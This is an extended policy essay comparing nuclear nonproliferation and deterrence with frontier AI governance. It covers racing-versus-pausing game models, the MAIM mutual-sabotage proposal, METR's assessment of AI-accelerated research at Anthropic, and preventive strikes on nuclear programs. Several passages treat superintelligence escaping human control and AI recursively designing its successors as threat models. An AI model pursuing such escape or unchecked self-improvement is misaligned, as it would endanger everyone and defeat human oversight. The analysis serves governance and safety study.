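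South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs in the 1980s. President F. W. de Klerk later said that his country had feared Soviet expansion and the Cuban troops in Angola, and could not count on outside help. If Soviet-backed forces attacked, the government reportedly planned to reveal the bombs, and perhaps test one, to shock the United States into intervening. It destroyed them in 1991, after the Soviet threat had faded, which fits the security model. But the government was also negotiating an end to white rule and may not have wanted to leave the bombs to its successors, which fits the domestic politics model about as well.

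Ukraine inherited roughly 1,900 long-range Soviet warheads in 1991, but Moscow kept the launch codes. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia in return for security assurances and fuel for its nuclear power plants. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), the security model does not explain the restraint of some states in dangerous regions, such as Ukraine. Russia has since annexed Crimea and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Nobody knows whether Ukraine could have made the warheads usable, or whether they would have deterred Russia, but other governments may well conclude that giving them up made Ukraine less safe.

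South Korea gave up its planned plutonium plant in 1976 under American pressure, and kept its American protection and its Canadian power reactor. Its restraint may not last if that protection looks weaker. *Examining contending explanatory models of nuclear proliferation*, which defends the security model against Sagan, warns that norms and democratic institutions alone may not stop American allies from building the bomb as nuclear threats to them grow.

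### The reactor without the weapon

All three countries could give up nuclear weapons and keep nuclear power. South Africa still runs a nuclear power station near Cape Town, Ukraine gets about half its electricity from reactors, and South Korea now builds them for export. The NPT offers the same arrangement to every member without nuclear weapons. Forgoing the bomb could reduce a country's security and prestige, but it barely slowed economic growth. It even saved money, since a bomb program brings in no revenue.

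Civilian and military uses were never perfectly separate. Reactors produce plutonium, and Sagan pointed out that the treaty encourages countries to build reactors and so increases the number that could one day build a bomb. But making a weapon takes a further step, either extracting the plutonium or enriching uranium well beyond what a power station needs. A country can skip that step and generate just as much electricity.

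### What a country would give up with AI

An AI system that finds flaws in a bank's software so that the bank can fix them can also find flaws in an enemy's. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, considers this overlap between economic and military value the most important barrier to restraint. The paper, last revised in November 2026, compares AI with older weapons on eight dimensions:

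| Dimension | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, mainly military | High, military | Extreme, military and economic |
| Overlap of military and economic motives | Small, despite a large civilian industry | Small, despite civilian nuclear power | Almost complete |
| Separating civilian from military use | Partly possible | Partly possible | Not possible |
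| Verification | Inspections for chemical weapons only | Inspectors can track materials | Difficult, though large computing sites are partly visible |
| Effect on reputation | Stigma | Stigma and prestige | Prestige |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Partial | None |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | High at the frontier, lower for copying |
| Time available for agreeing on controls | Decades | Decades | Possibly much less |

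All the ratings are Dasdan's qualitative judgments. Some rest on checkable facts, such as the lack of inspections for biological weapons, while the last entry for AI is presented as a conjecture. The first three rows largely describe the same difference, so AI's poor ratings on "most" of the eight dimensions are weaker evidence than they seem. The rating of "None" for substitutes also seems too strong, because a country that gave up the newest systems could still use last year's systems.

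The second row matters most for the cost of restraint, because private investors would lose money. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies are driving AI. No company lost a market when South Africa dismantled its bombs. By contrast, the chief executive of China's Alibaba has announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that the American developer Anthropic was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion, about what the American economy produces in a year, while preparing to sell shares to the public. The figure is promotional, but investors who believe even a tenth of it will fight hard against a ban.

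Falling behind in AI may also do more lasting harm than falling behind in nuclear weapons. China tested its first bomb 15 years after the Soviet Union and could still deter an attack, because a few surviving warheads are enough. In AI, the leader might keep pulling away. If two countries' systems double in capability every year and one country stops for a year, it falls to half the other's level and stays there after it resumes. If better systems also speed up research, the gap keeps widening. According to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of AI companies, the leading developers believe they could be close to automating AI research.

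Dasdan doubts that such leads would last, since rivals can steal a system, copy it or discover the same methods themselves. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave this view some support in early 2025, when it released models that reportedly reasoned well enough to call the incumbents' lead into question. If catching up is easy, a country that pauses loses less, but it also gains less safety because others can still catch up with the leader.

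### What 43 studies made of the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of a powerful technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. The usual justification for the comparison is that both technologies have civilian and military uses, affect the balance of power, and could do harm on a global scale. The works also repeatedly cite the same differences: AI is software, it changes faster, private industry dominates it, outsiders find it hard to monitor, and no event like Hiroshima has made governments agree about the danger.

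Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because many of its uses don't require the two cases to be alike. Nuclear strategy supplies concepts such as deterrence. Past failures serve as warnings, as the Baruch Plan does against proposals that lock in one country's lead. Equally bold ideas about AI are also easier to raise because governments once discussed international control of the atom. This is a good defense of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't support the transfer claim, which requires the two cases to be alike at least in whatever made the sacrifices of restraint acceptable to states.

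### Giving up only the frontier

A country that wanted to restrain AI could keep using existing systems in hospitals, offices and laboratories, and forgo only the training of much more capable ones. It would then lose the extra value of the next generation, which might be large but is less than the value of AI as a whole.

Such a limit would allow some military uses too. In Ukraine, by one account that Dasdan cites, about nine in ten strikes with exploding drones fail because the enemy jams the radio signal or the target is out of range. Both sides therefore want drones that can steer themselves. An army could hardly give these up during a war, but the limit wouldn't require it to, because software that fits on a small drone is far from superintelligence.

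"Chips for Peace," one of the proposals in Hatz's review, resembles the reactor bargain. Its members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits widely, and keep key inputs such as advanced chips from countries that stayed outside. It would be hard to separate the benefits to be shared from the technology to be restricted, because a better AI product is usually a more capable AI system, whereas a better power station is no closer to being a bomb. The restrictions would also be hard to enforce after a developer released a finished model, a risk that Hatz notes has no direct nuclear equivalent.

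In one respect, frontier AI should be easier to forgo than nuclear weapons. A government that builds a bomb expects it to threaten others, but a superintelligence that escapes control would also endanger its builder, so a state that takes this danger seriously has a selfish reason to stop.

### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Dasdan thinks that AI developers are probably in a trap in which each does better by speeding up, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all held back. Computer-checked proofs in the paper show that everyone speeds up if both conditions hold, but Dasdan concedes that the paper gives only informal arguments that they hold for AI.

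Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a model in which the first condition sometimes fails. Two states each choose to race toward superintelligence or to pause. On average, a state can expect

P × [s − (1 − s) × C] + (1 − P) × [r × (1 − W) − (1 − r) × C]

Here P is the state's chance of winning, s is the chance that its system stays under control if it wins, and r is the same chance for the rival's system if the rival wins. Each of s and r is 100 percent if the state in question pauses and 85 percent if it races. Roussel and colleagues based the 85 percent figure on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to the other state, where W is the winner's advantage. C is the harm from losing control, which both states suffer regardless of which one caused it.

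Take two equal rivals in a contest where the winner takes everything, so that W is 1. With a moderate amount of uncertainty about the technology, racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to about 68 percent. Its expected payoffs are then:

| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
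| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Whatever its rival does, a state does better by racing when C is 0.5 and by pausing when C is 2.5. When C is 1.5, its best choice is to do the same as its rival, so two states will pause if they trust each other and race if they don't. For these rivals, trust matters whenever C is between about 0.76 and 2.16.

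The result changes if one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 70 percent of the time when both states make the same choice. If C is between about 0.90 and 1.46, the leader does better by pausing, whatever the other state does, but the state behind does better by racing, because cutting corners is its best chance of overtaking the leader.

The thresholds also depend heavily on the other assumptions. If the loser still gets 30 percent of the value of winning, each of two equal rivals will pause whatever the other does once C passes about 1.22. If the uncertainty is half as large, the threshold rises to almost 9, because a small gain in speed is then much more likely to decide the race. Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible, since open letters, polls and government summits show growing fear of losing control. Growing confidence that superintelligence is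 possible would make a moratorium less plausible.

The model is a good counterexample to the claim that racing is always in a state's interest. It is less useful for estimating what restraint costs, because a state that pauses in the model can still win the full prize and loses no income while it waits. If lost growth also lowered the payoff from pausing by 0.1, racing would again have the higher payoff in the middle row of the table, whatever the rival did. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. The model has only two states, each chooses only once, and neither has to consider elections or companies.

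### What developers say they would accept

*Pacing the Frontier*, which employees signed in July 2026, describes something like the middle row. It says each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The signatories did not promise to slow down themselves.

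On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, went somewhat further in *People must remain in control of the future*. They called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but also proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI companies to agree on these limits and to require safeguards before each increase in capability. One possible measure is perplexity, which Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) describes as how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

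Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that Altman and Brockman "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control. But the limits they propose could loosen as confidence in safety methods grows. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is about right if companies can judge their own safeguards, but too harsh if they have to prove them to somebody else before moving on.

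In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He does want to slow development, and proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

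These are small sacrifices. If capability doubles every year, a complete halt of 90 days would leave a developer about 16 percent behind, and a 14-day halt would leave it less than 3 percent behind. None of these proposals would require anyone to give up frontier AI permanently, whereas countries without nuclear weapons promised to forgo them for as long as they stayed in the NPT.

Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on exports to China. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, that would suit the leader, which can pause because it expects to win anyway. China would be the state that is behind, which has more reason to race.

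## Mutual sabotage as a form of deterrence for AI

A state that is behind in AI can race, pause, or try to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that states will sabotage any rival that seems about to dominate the world through AI, and that the prospect of sabotage will deter states from trying. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. It is probably the most direct attempt to apply the nuclear lesson to AI, because rivals, rather than a world state, would impose the restraint.

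### Why rivals might not wait

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define AGI as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. The hope behind such a program is that one country gets there first and stays ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject this strategy of monopoly because other states would not sit by while it succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restated the argument six months later. It has five steps:

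1. A state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even find a way around nuclear deterrence.
2. Its rivals could not rely on its promises about how it would use that power.
3. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too.
4. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to disable the project before it succeeds.
5. They are able to do so, because frontier AI depends on enormous data centers, companies with lax security and fragile supplies of chips.

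A government that understands all this should not try for a monopoly.

The argument depends on one state getting far ahead, but American and Chinese AI were only months apart in 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a small lead could become a large one through an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research and design their own successors. If capability doubles every year, a six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader 64 times as capable.

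Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang order the possible responses by severity, from espionage and covert sabotage, through overt cyberattacks and physical attacks on AI facilities, to wider hostilities. Starting with the mildest gives the other side a chance to back down.

They also propose measures to make the standoff more stable. States would build data centers in remote places, so that an attack would kill few people and be less likely to start a war. They would agree on which kinds of AI projects are intolerable, and accept inspections so that nobody attacks a data center that only runs consumer services. They would also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals could no longer threaten them, much as the superpowers left their cities exposed under the ABM Treaty.

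### Retaliation and preemption

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat would destroy | The attacker's cities | The rival's AI project, and possibly much more |
| When a state carries it out | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival's project succeeds |
| Whether anyone must identify the attacker | Yes, or the victim cannot retaliate | No, because anonymous sabotage still stops a project |
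| What counts as crossing the line | A nuclear attack | Disputed; the main suggestion is an intelligence recursion |
| What makes the balance steadier | Weapons that can survive an attack | AI projects that cannot |

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD work. Everyone can recognize a nuclear attack, see it coming and tell who launched it. The victim's weapons will survive the attack and get through the attacker's defenses. The weapons do not act on their own, and both sides understand the situation. Wildeford and Delaney find four of these missing from MAIM and the other three doubtful.

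Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard for MAIM. They concede that MAD threatens retaliation while MAIM threatens preemption, and say they used the comparison mainly to explain the idea. They argue that a state trying only to stop a project has no need to retaliate or identify an attacker. They add that MAIM would have to last only some years, until states could verify each other's restraint.

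The reply works for attribution and for surviving a first strike, but the concession is large. A state that threatens retaliation can wait for proof of an attack, as Soviet commanders planned to. Under MAIM, a state has to act on a forecast, because by the time it has proof that its rival has superintelligence, it may no longer be able to respond. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that MAIM inverts the Cold War's logic, which rested on secure second strikes.

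This difference also weakens the claim that the nuclear record applies to AI. The eighty-one years without a nuclear attack are evidence about threats that no state had to carry out as long as every state did nothing. Under MAIM, a state that does nothing is safe only if its rival is also holding back. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, which is a closer precedent than the standoff between Washington and Moscow.

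### How well sabotage would have to work

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence:

1. Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the line.
2. The other side can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. It is believably able to carry out its threat.
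5. It is believably willing to.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the offender would gain.
7. The offender responds to costs and benefits.

He thinks MAIM has trouble with nearly all of them. Sabotage would probably delay a project without ending it, since developers can restore an earlier version of a damaged system and move work to other sites. A delay may not deter a government that thinks it is competing for permanent dominance.

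A 1 percent chance of nuclear retaliation could be enough to deter an attack because the loss would dwarf the gain. With sabotage, the gain may be much larger than the loss. Suppose a successful project is worth 1,000 to a government, and an attempt that sabotage stops costs it 100. If p is the chance that sabotage works, the attempt is worth

1,000 × (1 − p) − 100 × p

which is below zero only if p is more than about 91 percent.

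In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that the threat may be weaker still, because a government loses about as much by giving up its AI program as by having rivals wreck it, and so might as well proceed.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states would aim their threats at the riskiest methods, above all a recursion, and not at AI in general. This greatly changes the calculation. If a slower project that avoids those methods is worth 500, the government should avoid them whenever sabotage has more than about a 45 percent chance of working. MAIM therefore depends on what a state can keep by complying, as the NPT did when it let countries without the bomb have reactors. They add that sabotage could be useful even if it failed to deter, because a government that kept racing would have to spend money and time protecting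 its project.

The forum post *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* makes a broader objection, that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behavior. This goes too far, because the example with the slower project has an equilibrium in which nobody races if sabotage works well enough and the rival really would attack anyone who raced.

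Whether the rival would attack is harder to judge, because the great powers already deter each other with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Suppose a state counts domination by another state as a loss of 500 and nuclear war as a loss of 1,000. If an attack on the other state's project were certain to succeed but carried a 20 percent chance of nuclear war, the expected loss from attacking would be 200. Attacking would make sense only if the state thought it otherwise had more than a 40 percent chance of being dominated.

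Rehman and colleagues also doubt that either country could destroy enough of the other's AI industry without nuclear weapons, since there are hundreds of possible targets. Hendrycks and Khoja think the industry is more fragile, because the largest data centers are few and expensive, and produce too much heat to be easily put underground. They expect states to begin with milder measures and escalate only if those fail.

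Both sides may be right about different parts of the escalation ladder. Spying on a rival and quietly interfering with its work are believable threats because states already do such things, but they may delay a well-funded project by only a few months. An open attack on another nuclear power's territory could do lasting damage, but it is much harder to believe that anyone would order one. Escalating in steps helps a state show that it is serious, but it doesn't make an open attack any safer.

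### Watching a rival's research

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that neither country could follow the other's progress well enough for MAIM to work. Governments would mostly watch chips, computing power and data centers, but new algorithms can matter just as much. DeepSeek's January 2025 model surprised senior American officials and needed far less computing power than its American rivals. A breakthrough might also happen faster than spies could report it, and they would have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories that are working on frontier models.

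A spy who learns enough to judge a rival's progress may also learn enough to copy it. That risk would give each country more reason to hide its work or spread false information about it.

Arnold worries about two kinds of mistake. A government might miss a real bid for dominance, or it might attack a harmless project. For example, American officials could see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and conclude that China was racing to build superintelligence. If each side knows that the other might make this mistake, each has a reason to attack first. Schelling studied this reciprocal fear in 1958.

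False alarms would be common if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose one large project in twenty is such a bid, and that intelligence agencies raise the alarm for 90 percent of bids and 10 percent of harmless projects. Only about 32 percent of their alarms would be correct. A government that needed to be 40 percent sure before risking war should ignore them, and a rival that knew this would have little to fear. If inspections cut the false alarm rate from 10 percent to 2 percent, about 70 percent of alarms would be correct. Inspections would therefore protect harmless projects and make the threat of sabotage more believable.

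Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A state could avoid this problem by threatening targets it can already see, such as data centers in general or assets unrelated to AI, but he considers this unprecedented and close to blackmail. His objection may be too strong, because spying can provide some information before inspections begin, as satellites did in the Cold War.

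Hendrycks and Khoja also defend MAIM more broadly, arguing that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum support this point, since they list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of racing. But a doctrine can still make these dangers worse. Rehman and colleagues feared that if both countries openly planned to attack on ambiguous evidence, the result would be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

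Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have suggested that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a cyberattack that did enough damage to critical infrastructure, without saying how much was enough, and no one has taken down the American power grid. Like the absence of nuclear war, this is weak evidence, because rivals may have held back out of fear or may have had no good reason to attack. A vague line is also easier to tolerate for an act that hardly anybody would commit by accident than for AI development, where companies improve their models every month as a matter of business and could cross the line without meaning to.

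### An estimate of 25 percent

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims and gives each a probability. He assumes that the United States is ahead and China would do the sabotaging, though the logic would be the same with other countries.

The first claim is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would stop being a great power. He thinks this claim is about 70 percent likely to be true. An intelligence recursion could give the United States a decisive lead, and China watches American AI closely. On the other hand, even a superintelligence might struggle to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist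 James Fearon argues that AGI will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. If Fearon is right, nuclear powers need MAIM much less, because MAD would still protect them.

If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that it will sabotage American AI badly enough to delay it by six months or more. Chinese leaders could not trust American promises about what would happen after the United States won. But they would fear retaliation, and they might prefer to keep up by copying or stealing American models.

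His last figure, also 60 percent, is the chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Most Americans would care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world with AI, and China might offer to slow down as well. But backing down could look weak, and American leaders might think China was bluffing.

| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
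| China does not expect to lose its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it but does not carry out serious sabotage | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China sabotages American AI and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China sabotages American AI and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

The three figures are personal judgments, and the result is sensitive to small changes in them. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 39 percent, and lowering each by ten gives 15 percent.

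The third row matters as much as the last. Delaney's figures give a 40 percent chance that the United States refuses to back down if China carries out serious sabotage, and some of those confrontations might end in war. He separates the prediction that states will behave as MAIM describes from the recommendation that they should, and he thinks the recommendation depends on how one weighs a nuclear war against an uncontrolled superintelligence.

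MAD succeeds when nobody fires, but Delaney's 25 percent estimate counts MAIM as a success only if China delays American AI by at least six months through actual sabotage. His table has no row for the outcome Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope for, in which the threat alone is enough, so the true chance that MAIM restrains the United States could be somewhat higher than 25 percent. Delaney also leaves open whether the arrangement would last, since either country might later try to build superintelligence in secret.

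### A line that Anthropic is approaching by degrees

In 2025, Hendrycks first suggested an intelligence recursion as a red line. He thought it would probably take months, and that rivals could notice and disrupt it. Abecassis answered that AI would speed up research gradually, so a country could keep moving toward the line without ever giving its rivals a clear moment to object. Evidence from 2026 largely supports Abecassis on this point.

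METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing so far to an inspection of a frontier company. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and studying internal data on training and performance. They concluded that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

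Even with this access, METR was quite uncertain and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Its main measurement, based on benchmark scores, came to 1.9, but other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Another METR study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

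Anthropic has its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI." According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Early in November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended filing that it had done so, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, had already concluded that Anthropic had met the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July.

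If people with Anthropic's private data cannot agree on when the company crossed its own threshold, the Chinese government will find it hard to tell when an American company has crossed a threshold set by China, and it would usually have less information. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document described a factor above two as plausible. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could still argue that its rate of progress had hardly changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration is clear only if one includes the company's unreleased models.

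Rival governments could read METR's conclusion the day it came out, in reports such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. This is much like the tradeoff Coe and Vaynman described in arms inspections. Foreign spies may know more than the public does. Arnold thinks Chinese agents would have an easier time in American companies than American agents would in Chinese ones, so China might be able to enforce a line that the United States could not.

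This does not mean that Anthropic has begun an intelligence recursion, a term Hendrycks and Khoja reserve for research without human researchers. Anthropic still has many. But much of the acceleration could happen while people still do some of the research. Cotra estimates that AI may have to make each researcher about ten times as productive to double overall progress, because progress also depends on computing power, which AI has not increased as much. If AI did nine-tenths of the work almost instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go ten times faster. If people did only one-hundredth of the work, it would go a hundred times faster. In either case, a company could truthfully say that its research was not fully autonomous.

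The new evidence is more favorable to MAIM in one respect. Some critics had worried that recursion might take only days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Anthropic's acceleration has so far lasted about a year, and outsiders learned of it while it was happening. Rivals might not have another year, though. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

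The evidence gives reasons both to raise and to lower Delaney's estimate. Faster AI research should make Chinese leaders more likely to fear American dominance, but a gradual and partly hidden process gives them no obvious occasion to act. Raising his first figure from 70 to 80 percent and lowering his second from 60 to 50 would give 24 percent, almost the same as his original estimate. Mazarr thinks gradual progress also makes sabotage less necessary, because advantages would arrive unevenly and no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. That seems right if the pace stays near its present level. It is less reassuring if the pace keeps doubling, because progress that feels gradual to the people making it can still leave a rival far behind.

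States could also draw a line at some measured speed of research, such as twice or five times the old rate. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 suggests that states would argue about the measurement, and the company doing the research would hold most of the data. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering enough of them in one place to train a frontier model. Satellites and customs officers can see some of that. But a line that early would forbid things that American and Chinese companies already do every day, and he accepts that it would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

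## Evidence on preventive attack and alternatives to mutual sabotage

Under MAIM, a state would attack a rival's AI project before it succeeded. The relevant nuclear precedents are preventive attacks, which aim to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have. Several governments have bombed or sabotaged another country's nuclear program. If they attacked only weaker countries, these cases offer little support for a scheme in which the United States and China would threaten each other.

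### Programs that rivals left alone

After the Second World War, some American officers and public figures wanted to destroy the Soviet atomic project before it could threaten the United States. In 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, General Orvil Anderson of the Air War College told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week if ordered to. The Air Force suspended him, and President Truman publicly rejected preventive war. American planners expected Soviet troops to overrun much of Western Europe in any such war, and many officials thought a surprise attack would be immoral.

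The United States came closer to attacking China. In July 1963 the diplomat Averell Harriman sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting against the Chinese nuclear program, but Khrushchev showed no interest. President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, a month before China's first test. According to an earlier State Department study, a small Chinese arsenal would not greatly change the balance of power in Asia, bombers might miss undiscovered facilities, and China could rebuild within a few years. In 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union never attacked them.

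American officials held back partly because they feared retaliation and partly because they expected to be able to live with a nuclear-armed rival by deterring it. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to make deterrence useless would lack the second reason. The Soviet and Chinese cases may therefore lead us to underestimate how willing such a government would be to attack an AI project.

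### Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. People who favor preventive attack often cite the raid as a success. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources and found that its effects were more mixed. The raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult route to a bomb, but it also led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons program. Ten years later, despite the program's gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a weapon when defeat in the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the effort.

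Israel's attack on Syria in September 2007 was more successful, destroying a nearly finished reactor that North Korea had helped build. Syria denied that the reactor existed and did not retaliate, and there is no public evidence that it rebuilt. Syria depended on one site and one foreign supplier, and after 2011 it was fighting a civil war. An American or Chinese AI industry with hundreds of sites and its own engineers looks much more like Iraq's program after 1981 than Syria's in 2007.

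### Iran

Around 2009 and 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. According to MIRI's essay on MAIM, the worm probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced the broken machines and kept enriching uranium, and the attack did not start a war. This supports the view that covert sabotage is a believable threat but delays a program only briefly.

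In June 2025 Israel, joined by the United States, bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day war. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the attacks destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which Iran has declared but never let inspectors see. American estimates that summer put the delay to a possible bomb at anywhere from a few months to about two years. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attackers again hit nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

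Nobody outside Iran can now say with confidence how much of its nuclear program is left. The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium, 440.9 kilograms, dates from 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. Enriched further, that would be enough for about ten bombs. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency cannot establish the stockpile's present size, composition or location. According to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026), the agency also does not know exactly where the underground enrichment plant at Isfahan is, or whether it contains nuclear material.

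Inspectors have not returned to the sites bombed in 2025. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November. Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while it faces military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). Perry World House judges that American and Israeli efforts to destroy the facilities and force Iran to negotiate away its program have not succeeded so far. That judgment is fair for those aims, but Iran still has no known nuclear weapon, and the attackers may have mainly wanted to gain time.

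Iran is an awkward precedent for MAIM, whose supporters hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. The attacks there ended inspectors' access to the most important sites. They also wrecked buildings but left the uranium unaccounted for. A copy of a trained AI model would be much easier to hide than 440 kilograms of uranium, although running many copies would still require a data center.

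Sabotage is in one respect more attractive against AI than against nuclear programs, because delaying the leader of an AI race by two years might put the attacker in front. A bomb built two years late deters about as well as one built on time, so delaying a nuclear program achieves little unless something else changes in the meantime.

### Great powers, or countries that can hit back

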